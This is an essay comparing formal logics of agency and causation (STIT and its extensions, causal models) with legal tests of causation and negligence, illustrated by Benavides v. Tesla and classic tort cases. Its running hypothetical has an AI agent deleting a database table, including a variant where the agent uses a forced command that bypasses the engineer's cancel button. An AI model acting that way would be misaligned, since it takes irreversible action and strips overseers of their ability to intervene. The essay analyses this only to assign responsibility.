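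The achievement operator, which traces a result back to the choice that guaranteed it, has the same bias towards the last person to act. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) illustrates this with a prisoner's petition for clemency in Montana, where the governor could free the prisoner only if a board recommended it. If both are in favour, the operator credits the release to the governor alone, even though he needed the board's recommendation, because his decision removed the last possibility that the prisoner would stay in prison.

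In Shi's other example, which involves a single agent, a doctor has a treatment that is sure to work but leaves a critically ill patient unattended for six days. The doctor gives the treatment on the seventh day, and the patient recovers. The doctor has seen to the recovery, because the treatment guaranteed it, but hardly deserves praise, since the patient could have died during those six days. Shi proposes a stricter definition, which also requires that the agent could have guaranteed the outcome from the start. This definition would clear Beth.

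Some designers of decision procedures deliberately have people decide in a set order. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce responsibility gaps, which are outcomes for which nobody is responsible. In one of its examples, the order makes a specific driver responsible if there is an accident. Setting an order is useful when everyone needs to know in advance whose job it is to prevent the harm, but it is less useful for finding out who caused the harm, because changing the order can change who is responsible even if everyone does the same thing.

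In the database case, if the engineer can cancel the agent's command only at the moment it is sent, neither of them alone sees to the loss. But if the command waits in a queue for five minutes, during which she can cancel it, and she lets her last chance go by, she has seen to the loss and the agent has not. An engineer who supervises hundreds of commands a day would be the last person able to stop each of them. Adding a knowledge condition would excuse her if she never saw the command, but it would not make the agent responsible.

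### Can a better model fix this?

Describing Alice's act more finely does not solve this problem for STIT. Canavotto mentions the suggestion that Alice's options should include a way of shooting that guarantees Dan's death. But independence applies to this option too. If Beth can hit Alice's arm whatever Alice does, then some history contains both this way of shooting and Beth's blow. Dan would have to die on that history, so Beth could not have saved him after all. We also cannot give Alice the option of "shooting without interference", because Alice does not control whether Beth interferes.

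The defence works when the agent had a method that nobody could block. Suppose the AI agent can send either an ordinary delete command, which the engineer can cancel, or a forced one, which she can't. If the backup is corrupt and the agent sends the forced command, it sees to the loss. A reviewer would want to know about this difference anyway, since bypassing the button is worse than leaving it working. But the defence does not help with an agent that sends the ordinary command.

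Another defence keeps Alice's options as they are and changes the outcome attributed to her. By shooting, Alice saw to it that Dan would die unless Beth hit her arm. This is true on both histories in the first row of the table, and it was not settled, because it is false if neither woman acts. It describes what Alice did better, and the same approach gave a useful result about exposing the data to loss.

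However, it would be just as true if Beth had hit Alice's arm and Dan had survived, so it does not distinguish a killing from an attempt. A claim of the same form is also true of Beth, who saw to it by standing still that Dan would die if Alice shot him. Each woman saw to one half of what was needed for his death, and the logic does not identify which half was the killing. A narrower outcome works better for the beheaded woman. If she died at eight o'clock and the poison could not have killed her before ten, the person who cut off her head saw to it that she was dead at eight.

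Canavotto prefers to accept that standard STIT applies only where agents act independently, and she extends the logic to cover other cases. Her extended operators, which also appear in *Causal Agency and Responsibility* (2021), make Alice responsible for Dan's death in the original case. "Independently" must mean more here than STIT's independence condition, because the model of Alice and Beth satisfies that condition. Alice and Beth don't act independently in this stronger sense because Beth can interfere with the effect of Alice's act.

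This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many incidents. The reviewer could not rely on STIT wherever an engineer, a monitoring program or another AI agent could have stopped the harm. Cases like the vase are also excluded, because chance can come between an act and its effect even when only one agent is involved. The restriction still allows some incidents, such as a deletion that could not fail, with a corrupt backup and no cancel button. In these cases the AI agent both caused the loss and saw to it. But the better a company's safeguards are, the fewer of its incidents will be of this kind.

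## Can STIT be extended to express the legal tests?

A standard STIT model records which histories each agent's choice leaves open, but not what the agent was doing or whether anyone was in the way. Canavotto adds this information in a logic she developed with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, which lets her write both legal tests of causation as formulas. She can also explain why Alice, who shoots Dan while Beth stands frozen, is responsible for his death even though Alice did not guarantee it.

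### Action types and opposition

An *action type* is a repeatable kind of action together with its agent, such as Alice's shooting Dan. In the extended logic, every history through a moment has a label listing one action type for each agent. The histories on which Alice shoots form one of her options, and those on which she stands still form the other. Independence and the other STIT conditions still apply. The label describes what each agent is in the process of doing, so Alice can be shooting Dan on a history where he survives.

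The logic also has a relation of *opposing* between actions. One action opposes another if people would generally expect it to interfere with the other. For example, Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting. Opposition need not be mutual. Shooting Dan opposes his skipping rope, but his skipping does not oppose the shooting. Formally, the logic requires only that no action opposes itself and that whatever opposes one person's act also opposes any group action that includes that act.

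An *expected result* of an action is whatever would follow if nobody opposed it. Formally, A is an expected result of α if

□(do*(α) → XA).

Here do*(α) means that the agent does α and nobody does anything that opposes it. XA means that A is true at the next moment. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shooting, because he dies on every history where she shoots and Beth leaves Alice's arm alone. It is not an expected result of Beth's standing still, because Dan lives if Beth stands still and Alice does not shoot.

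### The two tests as formulas

Under Canavotto's but-for formula, an action is a but-for cause of A if A happens next and, with everyone else's actions held fixed, every other action open to the agent would have guaranteed that A was false. Her NESS formula requires the action to belong to a set of performed actions that together guarantee A, where no smaller part of the set does so.

She applies the tests to an example in which Alice tries to close a shop, Beth grabs her to stop her, and Carl walks in instead of going home. Beth's grab passes the but-for test as a cause of Carl being inside, because Alice would otherwise have shut the door. Carl's decision to enter also passes. Alice's attempt to close the shop fails, because Carl would also be inside if she had left it open.

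If Diana also pushes Carl through the door, hard enough to get him in whatever the others do, no action passes the but-for test any longer. But Beth's grab and Carl's entering are sufficient together, though neither is sufficient alone, and Diana's push is sufficient by itself. Beth, Carl and Diana therefore all pass the NESS test.

Neither formula exactly matches the legal test it is modelled on. A negligence court compares the conduct with one careful alternative, whereas Canavotto's but-for formula requires *every* alternative to avoid the harm. Suppose the backup is corrupt and the database agent can delete the table, overwrite it with zeros, or ask an engineer. By this formula, deleting is no longer a but-for cause of the loss, because overwriting would also have destroyed the data. An operator could therefore make an agent's deletion fail the test by giving the agent a second way to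 destroy the data.

The NESS formula is narrower than the legal test. Wright's sufficient sets can include oxygen, dry fuel or a later failure of the backup, but Canavotto's contain only agents' actions at a single moment. If the harm depends partly on chance, no set of actions guarantees it, so nothing is a NESS cause under the formula.

### Potential, strong and plain responsibility

Canavotto builds three notions of responsibility on these tests:

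- An agent is *potentially responsible* for A if A happens, A was not settled, and A is an expected result of what the agent does.
- An agent is *strongly responsible* if, in addition, its action is a but-for cause of A and it had another action available.
- An agent is *plainly responsible* if, in addition to the conditions for potential responsibility, its action is a NESS cause of A and it had another action available.

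The same definitions apply to groups. The table gives the verdicts on Dan's death in four cases. In the last, Alice and Carl both fire at Dan while Beth stands by, but Diana runs in front of Carl and his bullet hits her instead.

| Case | Who | Sees to it (STIT) | But-for | NESS | Potential | Strong | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice shoots, Beth stands by | Alice | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
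| | Beth | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Alice and Carl shoot, and either shot suffices | each | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| | the pair | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Alice and Carl push, and both pushes are needed | each | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| | the pair | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diana blocks Carl's shot, Alice's shot kills | Alice | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
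| | Carl | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The first case comes out as most people would want. When Beth stands still, her conduct passes both tests of causation, but she is not responsible for Dan's death in any of the three senses, because it was not an expected result of her standing still. The same is true of the engineer with the cancel button. If the AI agent deletes the table and she does not press the button, the agent is strongly and plainly responsible for the loss and she is not, and it no longer matters whether she was awake.

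When each of two shots is sufficient for the outcome, plain STIT already gives a better result than the but-for test, which neither shot passes. Plain responsibility gives the same result as STIT, but strong responsibility fails in the same way as the but-for test.

The new notions differ from the law in the case of the pushes. Each push is a but-for cause and a NESS cause, so a court would readily find factual causation. But neither pusher is individually responsible in any of Canavotto's senses, because a single push would not have made Dan fall. She reads the expected-result condition as a check that the agent made a substantial contribution, and compares it to the distinction in criminal law between a legal cause and a merely factual one. On her account, a group is responsible only when no member alone is responsible for the outcome, a situation philosophers call the problem of many hands.

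That is a reasonable account of when groups matter, but a poor reason to excuse the pushers. Someone who shoves a man at a cliff edge while another person is also shoving him has not contributed by accident. The same gap would appear if two AI agents each deleted one replica of a table, because the pair would be responsible for the loss of the data but neither agent would be individually, even if each knew what the other was doing.

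Carl's blocked shot makes him potentially responsible, and Canavotto remarks that he could be charged with attempted murder at most. Potential responsibility corresponds only loosely to attempt, because potential responsibility for a death requires that somebody died. If Alice had missed, Carl would not have been even potentially responsible, but he would still have made the same attempt.

### How the new notions relate to seeing to it

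An agent is potentially responsible for whatever it sees to, because if its choice guarantees A, then A holds on every history on which it performs the action, including those on which nobody opposes it. An individual who sees to A is also plainly responsible for A, because its own action is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient subset. A group, however, can see to A without being plainly responsible for it. The two shooters together saw to Dan's death, but the action of either one would have been sufficient without the other's.

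Conversely, potential responsibility implies seeing to A whenever nobody can oppose the agent's action. So for individuals in a world without interference, seeing to A and plain responsibility are the same thing. Standard STIT is the special case in which agents do not interfere with one another.

For individuals, the extension therefore adds to STIT's attributions without removing any. Alice is still responsible for Beth's fainting at the sound of the shot, and an agent that deletes a table is still responsible for the combination of a missing table and a backup that somebody else ruined.

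The labels "strong" and "plain" also mislead once chance comes in, because an agent can be strongly responsible without being plainly responsible. Suppose Beth does hit Alice's arm, but the blow diverts only one shot in ten, and Dan dies. His death is an expected result of an unopposed shot, and he would have lived if Alice had not fired, so she is strongly responsible. But no combination of actions guaranteed his death, so she is not plainly responsible. This cannot happen when the agents' combined actions settle the outcome, because if the others' actions do not guarantee the outcome without Alice's, every sufficient set must include hers.

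When opposition is unavoidable, the formula for expected results holds trivially. If a program jams delete commands on every history through the moment, do*(α) is never true, so the formula holds for any A. An agent that tries to delete a table is then potentially responsible for anything that happens next and was not already settled, including the weather. The tests of actual causation usually exclude such results from the two more demanding notions.

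In the original database case, where the backup might have worked, none of the three notions applies to the agent. Loss of the data is not an expected result of deleting the table, because on one history nobody interferes and the backup loads. If we instead model the backup as an agent whose successful load opposes the deletion, and hold its failure fixed, the agent that deleted the table is both strongly and plainly responsible. But this models two events five minutes apart as a single step and treats a scheduled job as able to choose.

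### Necessary groups and outcomes left to chance

Sergot makes more progress in handling chance while adding much less to STIT. He again starts from the minimal sufficient groups, the smallest ones that guarantee an outcome, whose members count as its contributors.

He sets beside them a second kind of group, modelled on the NESS test. A group is *necessary* for an outcome if all the agents together guarantee it but the agents outside the group do not. In one of his examples, a bomb needs one officer and one of her designated technicians to press their buttons. Officer a has technicians c and d, and officer b has only c. If all four press, the groups are:

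| Minimal sufficient groups | Minimal necessary groups |
|---|---|
| a and c | a and b |
| a and d | a and c |
| b and c | c and d |

The groups differ, but both columns contain all four people. If c does not press, the only minimal sufficient group is a and d together, and the minimal necessary groups are a alone and d alone. Officer b, who pressed her button to no effect, then appears in neither column.

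Sergot states that the two methods always pick out the same contributors, provided the outcome was not settled. The proof uses the fact that a group is necessary exactly when it shares a member with every sufficient group. If a group shared no member with some sufficient group, the agents outside it would guarantee the outcome without its help.

1. Suppose x belongs to a minimal sufficient group S. Take everyone outside S and add x. Any sufficient group other than S has a member outside S, and S itself contains x, so this new group is necessary. Now drop members for as long as the group stays necessary. We can never drop x, because x is the only member it shares with S. So x belongs to a minimal necessary group.
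2. Suppose x belongs to a minimal necessary group N. Without x, N is no longer necessary, so some sufficient group T shares no member with the rest of N. Shrink T to a minimal sufficient group. N must still share a member with it, and that member can only be x.

A reviewer can therefore look for contributors by asking which groups were sufficient for the outcome or which were necessary for it.

For outcomes that depend on luck, no group is sufficient, and Sergot asks instead what a group could have prevented. With everyone else's actions held fixed, could the group have acted so that the outcome was certain not to happen? If so, and if the outcome did happen, the group bears a kind of responsibility for it. With Ag for the set of all agents and Ag∖G for those outside group G, the formula is

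A ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]¬A.

In this sense, whoever moved the vase out into the rain is responsible for it getting wet. The database agent is responsible for the data loss on the same grounds, and we don't have to treat the backup as an agent to reach that conclusion.

His other formula approaches the matter through the deliberative operator:

A ∧ [G dstit]⟨Ag⟩A.

Here ⟨Ag⟩A means that A is still possible given what all the agents are doing. The full formula therefore means that A happened and the group saw to it that A could happen. This is close to the earlier observation that the database agent exposed the data to loss, but it also requires that the loss occurred, which separates a disaster from a near miss.

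Again, the same people belong to minimal groups under both formulas, but the formulas sometimes group them differently. Suppose eight members of a firing squad all shoot, and each shot may or may not kill. Only the whole squad could have made sure that the prisoner lived, so the formula about prevention yields one minimal group of eight. But each member alone saw to it that the prisoner might die, so the other formula yields eight minimal groups of one.

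Both formulas still require a guarantee, though now it is a guarantee of safety. In the case of the two vehicles in the snow, a 12% risk of a crash remained even if both braked, so no group could have ruled the crash out and, under the formulas, nobody is responsible for it. The formulas also cannot distinguish Alice from Beth, since each could have saved Dan without any change in what the other did. Sergot endorses them only where the agents' actions are causally independent.

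### What causal models add

Joseph Halpern complains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the NESS test looks formal but lacks a definition of when a set of events is *sufficient* for another. STIT supplies one, in which a set of choices is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome holds on every history the choices leave open. Halpern instead argues in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the definition needs causal models.

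The difference shows in cases of preemption. In an example Beckers uses, two assassins fire at a victim. The faster assassin's bullet kills him, and he collapses out of the path of the other bullet. Each shot was enough to make his death certain. In a one-step STIT model, both assassins therefore saw to the death, both shots are NESS causes, and both assassins are plainly responsible, even though the slower one did not kill him.

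Beckers traces the problem to how Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees put the NESS test into game theory. They treat the outcome as a direct function of the players' strategies, which leaves out intermediate events, such as a bullet hitting or missing. Canavotto describes her NESS formula as a STIT version of theirs, so the objection applies to her logic too. Adding opposition does not help, because even if we count the fast shot as opposing the slow one, the slow shot still guarantees the death.

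A causal model includes the missing steps. Let A1 and A2 stand for the two assassins' shots, H1 and H2 for their bullets' hitting, and D for the death:

- H1 = A1
- H2 = A2 and not H1
- D = H1 or H2

The best-known definition of a cause in such a model is by Halpern and Judea Pearl. In its modified version, a set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the facts and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing the facts changes the outcome when some other variables are held at their actual values. Third, no smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.

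Removing the fast assassin's shot does not by itself save the victim, because the slow bullet would then hit him. But if we also hold fixed the fact that the slow bullet did not hit, the victim lives, so the fast shot was a cause. The slow shot was not a cause, because removing it does not save him from the fast bullet, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. When both bullets strike at once, only the two shots together meet the conditions, but Halpern counts each part of a joint cause as a cause.

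Holding variables fixed can also make the definition count too many things as causes. Suppose A loads a gun for B, but B does not pull the trigger. C shoots the prisoner, and would have held fire if B had pulled the trigger. Loading the gun did not contribute to the death, yet the definition makes it part of a cause. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, because the gun would have been empty and C would have held fire. Neither change alone would have saved him.

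Beckers prefers a version of NESS that follows causal chains. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) takes from Wright the idea that a cause may work through a sequence of steps, each of which passes the NESS test. This distinguishes the two assassins, since only the fast shot leads to the death through a hit. But the chain test alone counts too many things as causes. If the fast assassin never fires, the absence of his bullet leaves the victim standing in the path of the slow one, so his *not* shooting becomes a cause of the death. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition: the agent must have had an alternative that would not have produced the outcome along the same chain or part of it. Shooting would have led to the death along part of the chain that runs through not shooting, so not shooting is no longer a cause.

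### Causes and strategies over time

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that causal models have no account of time and do not distinguish actions from effects. The situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, represents time and makes that distinction. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, use it to model agents who act simultaneously at each step.

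Their method works backwards from the harm. They find the step at which the harm came about and after which it persisted, then the earlier steps that made that step possible or effective. Within each step, they keep only a minimal sufficient set of moves and replace all others with waiting. The result is a causal chain. One harm may have several such chains.

In their example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break it, while Billy needs one. Suzy throws once, and later both throw together and the bottle breaks. This is overdetermination, and it gives two chains, one with Suzy's moves and one with Billy's. No chain contains both final throws. In a case of preemption, Suzy has already thrown twice before Billy throws, so Billy's throw is in no chain because the bottle was already broken. A one-step logic cannot express preemption.

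Karimian and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of responsibility. A group is *causally responsible* if every member contributed to the same complete chain by making a move other than waiting. It is *passively responsible* if the harm occurred and the group could have prevented it at some earlier point by following a different strategy, given everyone else's strategies. A group that meets both conditions has *combined* responsibility.

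They prove that neither of the first two notions implies the other, using a story about a poisoned drink. Two killers each add half a lethal dose. A waiter serves the drink, and if the waiter had not, one of the killers would have served it a moment later. A guard could have stepped in but did not.

| | Causal | Passive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
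| The guard | no | yes | no |

The distinction helps with cases where one person was the last who could have stopped a harm. When the engineer lets a queued delete command through, standard STIT attributes the loss to her alone. Under these definitions, the engineer is only passively responsible, and the AI agent has combined responsibility because its command belongs to the chain and it could have asked instead of issuing it.

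A drawback of this is that waiting never counts as a cause. A hospital that turns away a patient it could have cured, or a company that never tests its backups, can be passively responsible at most. Courts treat such omissions as causes when there was a duty to act. The waiter is causally responsible even without knowing about the poison. Karimian and colleagues leave knowledge, intention and obligation to later work, along with how to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

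### What the modeller supplies, and whether it is still STIT

All these repairs need information that is not in the tree of histories. To apply Canavotto's logic, somebody must choose the relevant agents, describe what each was doing, and list which actions oppose which. Like Halpern on causal models, she regards disagreement over such choices as healthy because it moves the dispute from the definition of causation to the facts of the case.

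But the modeller's choices about which actions oppose each other can decide the verdict. If the modeller forgets to record that hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting, Dan's death is no longer an expected result of the shot and Alice is not responsible for it in any sense. If the modeller declares that Carl's standing still opposes Alice's push, she becomes strongly responsible for a death that the table assigns only to the pair. The formal conditions permit both models. In the database case, it would matter whether the log entry reads "deleting the table" or "destroying the data", because a successful backup interferes only with the second. Canavotto suggests that one might define opposition by the goals of actions, or by how much one action lowers the chance that another succeeds, but she leaves this open.

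Cases that unfold over time need another extension. Suppose a reviewer asks whether the engineer would have approved the deletion if the AI agent had asked first. The tree contains histories on which she approves it and histories on which she refuses. In further work on counterfactuals, Canavotto chooses between such histories by marking each agent's actions as either in line with its default behaviour or deviant. In her example, David bets heads on a coin toss and loses to Max, who can see the bet and picks a two-headed or two-tailed coin to beat it. David would still have lost if he had bet tails, but only because Max always plays this way. The reviewer would likewise have to establish the engineer's habits from her past approvals or her instructions.

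Sergot ends his survey of extensions by asking, "Is it then still stit?" His group formulas clearly are, since they use only choices and histories, but like STIT itself they cannot distinguish a killer from a bystander. Canavotto's logic keeps the tree, the choices and the independence of agents, and the deliberative operator is definable in it. But two of her models can have the same tree and still give opposite verdicts, because they differ in what opposes what. The modeller therefore makes the causal judgement when listing the oppositions, and STIT is then used to derive its consequences.

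Hendriks (2019), in *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, argues that STIT and causal models each represent parts of responsibility that the other handles badly, and notes that few people have studied how the two are related. Causal models are better at tracing how a harm came about. STIT's advantage, according to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), is that it combines easily with operators for knowledge. A reviewer who wants to know both what the deletion caused and what the agent knew when it chose to delete can use the two together instead of working with causal models alone.

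## What does the law require beyond factual causation?

An act can pass both tests of factual causation without making anyone liable. In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the harm falls within the scope of liability. A later act by somebody else may defeat the claim, and special rules govern failures to act. If several parties were at fault, the court may have to divide the damages among them. A Florida lawsuit about a driver-assistance system raised nearly all of these issues.

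### Benavides v. Tesla

One night in 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which only assists the driver, who has to watch the road throughout. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee was on a two-lane county road in Key Largo, pressing the accelerator to drive at 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

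McGee settled with the victims' side, which then took Tesla to trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features whose absence allegedly made the car defective:

- a geofence, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
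- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The claimants also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury considered both the defect and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm.

In basic STIT, by contrast, McGee saw to the crash and Tesla did not. Until the last moment at which McGee could have braked in time, nothing Tesla had done guaranteed a crash. By keeping his eyes off the road past that moment, McGee made the crash certain, assuming nobody else could have prevented it. Tesla (2025) reached much the same conclusion in its motion to overturn the verdict, calling McGee the "sole cause" of the accident. Autopilot did not see to the crash either. According to the motion, the car had detected the parked SUV, but only in a "shadow mode"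 that collected data and could neither brake nor steer.

Tesla did, however, see to it that McGee could use Autopilot on that road. Its design guaranteed this, and this was not already settled when Tesla designed the car, because a geofence would have prevented it. Whether Tesla is therefore liable for the death depends on conditions that basic STIT does not include.

### Duty and breach

A defendant is liable in negligence only to people it owed a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a man onto a train knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim. The guards may have been careless with the man's package, but nothing about it suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, so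 they had not wronged her.

The defendant must also have broken the duty by failing to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The court held that the barge's owner was partly at fault. Suppose that checking a backup takes $50 of an engineer's time, one backup in a hundred is corrupt, and losing the data would cost $100,000. The expected loss is then $1,000, so by Hand's formula it is negligent to delete the table without checking.

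Deontic STIT, which adds an obligation operator O to the logic, can express a breach quite directly:

O[a]B ∧ ¬[a]B.

This means that agent a ought to guarantee B but does not. It is harder to explain where the obligation comes from. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, it comes from how good each history is. The expected-value version gives a result close to Hand's formula, so the agent ought to check the backup. His subjective ranking, which ignores probability, produces no such obligation.

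Legal duties also come from statutes and contracts, though, and may not track the best consequences. A speed limit applies even on an empty road. In 1993 the philosopher Paul Bartha adapted an older idea of Alan Ross Anderson's that suits such duties better. The modeller marks with V each history on which somebody has broken a rule. An agent is then obliged to guarantee B if

□(¬[a]B → V),

so that every history on which it fails to guarantee B has the mark. With this method, the modeller can put the speed limit straight into the model.

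Neither method represents the person to whom the agent owes the duty, which was the decisive point in *Palsgraf*. A modeller could use a separate mark for each potential claimant, but would have to know who owed what to whom before applying the logic. Deontic STIT can therefore represent duty and breach but cannot establish that a duty exists.

Canavotto points out that people ask who is responsible only when somebody has broken a moral or legal norm. Her thesis also covers agents who have already broken a norm or cannot obey all the norms that apply to them, but for these cases she switches from STIT to dynamic logic, which treats actions as transitions between states. Her formulas for causation and her account of norms therefore belong to different systems.

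The claims against Tesla were about a defective product, so the jury had to assess the car rather than Tesla's care in designing it. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. An expected-value version of deontic STIT could express much of this test. Under the second, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a ranking of histories can't determine what consumers expect. The victims' lawyers used public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to show what a buyer might have believed about Autopilot.

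### Foreseeable harms and relevant risks

Courts hold a negligent defendant liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The leading case is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), named after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council rejected the wharf owner's claim.

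In 1966, the Privy Council decided a second case about the same fire, this time in favour of the owners of two damaged ships. The evidence now showed that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognised a small risk of fire, which he could have avoided at no cost. Both cases involved the same spill and chain of events, but they came out differently because of the evidence about what the engineer ought to have known.

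The Third Restatement limits liability in another way, to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was negligent because she might have shot someone, not because it was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

STIT has no counterpart to either limit. An outcome is possible if it is true on at least one history, however improbable, which is a much weaker condition than foreseeability. One could add probabilities and call a harm foreseeable if the "reasonable" agent that Ramírez Abarca uses to define negligence would have assigned it more than some minimum probability. But the modeller would have to supply both the minimum and the reasonable agent's beliefs, and those beliefs decided the two Wagon Mound cases.

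The Restatement's limit is harder to add because it depends on why the conduct was wrong. Ramírez Abarca's ranking can show that handing over the gun is worse than keeping it, but not which danger makes it worse. One possible fix is to give each kind of harm its own value and then ignore one kind at a time. Handing over the gun would be fine if shootings did not matter, so shootings are within the scope of liability, but it would still be wrong if broken toes did not matter, so the broken toe is outside that scope.

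But this remedy has the same weakness as the but-for test. Speeding through a village endangers both pedestrians and other drivers, and either danger is enough to make it wrong. Speeding would still be wrong if one ignored one of these dangers, whichever it was, so neither group's injuries would be within the scope. A version modelled on the NESS test would avoid this result, because a risk would count if it belonged to a set of risks just sufficient to make the conduct wrong.

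In *Benavides*, the driver, McGee, was distracted, which is the risk that the missing camera was supposed to reduce. Marquette University Law School notes that every fatal Autopilot crash had involved a distracted driver. If McGee ignored the car's warnings, Autopilot switched off until he shifted into park and back into drive. This happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

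### Other people's later acts

A free and deliberate act by someone else often relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses Hart and Honoré's account of this rule. In one of their examples, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, and just as the flames are dying, B deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and Hart and Honoré hold that B, not A, caused this. In a legal case they also discuss, the defendant had carelessly left a lift shaft open, and a boy who knew the lift was not there pretended to be its operator and invited the claimant to step in. The defendant was not liable for the claimant's injuries.

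An abnormal coincidence can have the same effect. If A knocks B to the ground and at that moment a tree falls on B and kills him, A caused the bruises but not the death.

There are exceptions. If a driver leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and someone steals it, Hart and Honoré still count the driver's carelessness as a cause, because people are known to exploit such opportunities. A hurricane that spreads a fire also does not relieve the person who lit it of responsibility if they knew from a reliable forecast that the hurricane was coming.

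STIT's version of this rule applies far too widely. It clears the earlier agent whenever a later one could still have prevented the outcome. It clears A in the petrol case, but it also clears Alice, even though Beth was too frightened to stop her, and Tesla, because McGee could have braked. STIT does not distinguish deliberate acts from careless ones.

One could limit the rule to later agents who were actively responsible for the harm in Ramírez Abarca's motivational sense, which requires that they guaranteed it knowingly and intentionally. B meets this condition, but Beth and McGee do not. In basic STIT, A never saw to the forest fire, so the limit would have to be added to a logic such as Canavotto's, which counts some acts that guarantee nothing as causes. The car thief also meets the condition, so the logic would need a list of the opportunities that people commonly exploit as well.

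Tesla emphasised in its motion that McGee had misused the car. Judge Beth Bloom had held before the trial that his admittedly unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). His mistake was not independent of the product if the product encouraged it.

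### Causal judgement or policy?

How much of this a logic of agency could capture depends on what kind of rules these are. Hart and Honoré argue that courts use the distinction people ordinarily draw between causes and mere conditions. When an arsonist burns down a house, people call the arsonist a cause of the fire and don't mention the oxygen, though the fire needed both. For Hart and Honoré, a cause is typically a voluntary act or something abnormal, with no later act or coincidence of the relevant kind intervening.

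Others regard the limits on liability as policy. In *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), another case against Tesla, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington quotes a state court's view that legal causation "rests on policy considerations" about how far liability should extend. Richard Wright likewise insists that causation is purely factual and that courts can keep it separate from policy.

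Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, disagrees with Wright about both factual and legal causation. Courts drop the but-for test when two assassins aim at the same victim, and choosing a different test is a legal decision, so even "factual" causation is partly a matter of law. Broadbent also thinks that some rules on legal causation simply apply our ordinary idea of a cause.

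If Hart and Honoré are right, a logic could in principle reproduce the rules on intervening acts, provided it can represent what is voluntary and what is normal. Lipton accepts that law and ordinary thought share a concept of causation, but he finds faults in Hart and Honoré's account of it. He points out that many causes are normal, such as the sunlight that warms a rock. He also considers a driver who speeds for a while, slows down and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If the driver had not sped, he would have reached the junction later and missed the lorry. Yet the speeding was not a cause, because it did not make an accident more likely. Probabilistic versions of STIT could express the condition that a cause must make its effect more likely.

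If the rules are matters of policy, a formula can describe the limits courts have set so far, but that is no reason to expect the next court to set the same ones.

The bracken example supports Hart and Honoré, since most people would say that B burned down the forest. The exceptions look more like policy. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht after escaping from an island camp while the officers in charge of them were asleep. They acted deliberately, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because the officers had a duty to control them. Whether a deliberate act relieves an earlier wrongdoer therefore depends partly on who had a duty to prevent it. Lipton's response to the lift shaft example also supports this view. He observes that we might still say that leaving the shaft open was a cause of the injuries, even if we do not hold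 the defendant responsible for them. A logic of agency can probably capture the central cases of intervening acts, but it would need input from the law to handle foreseeability and the exceptions.

### Failures to act

Courts rarely hold people liable for failing to help. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man jumped into a deep trench of water on Bigan's land and drowned. His widow claimed that Bigan had urged him to jump and then did nothing to save him. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected her claim, partly because Bigan had no legal duty to rescue an adult who had chosen to jump. A duty to act usually requires something more, such as a contract, a special relationship or having created the danger.

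Passive responsibility in STIT requires only the power to prevent the harm, so if Bigan could certainly have pulled the man out, he was passively responsible, as was any stranger who could have done the same. Deontic STIT can correct this by adding an obligation:

A ∧ ◇[a]¬A ∧ O[a]¬A.

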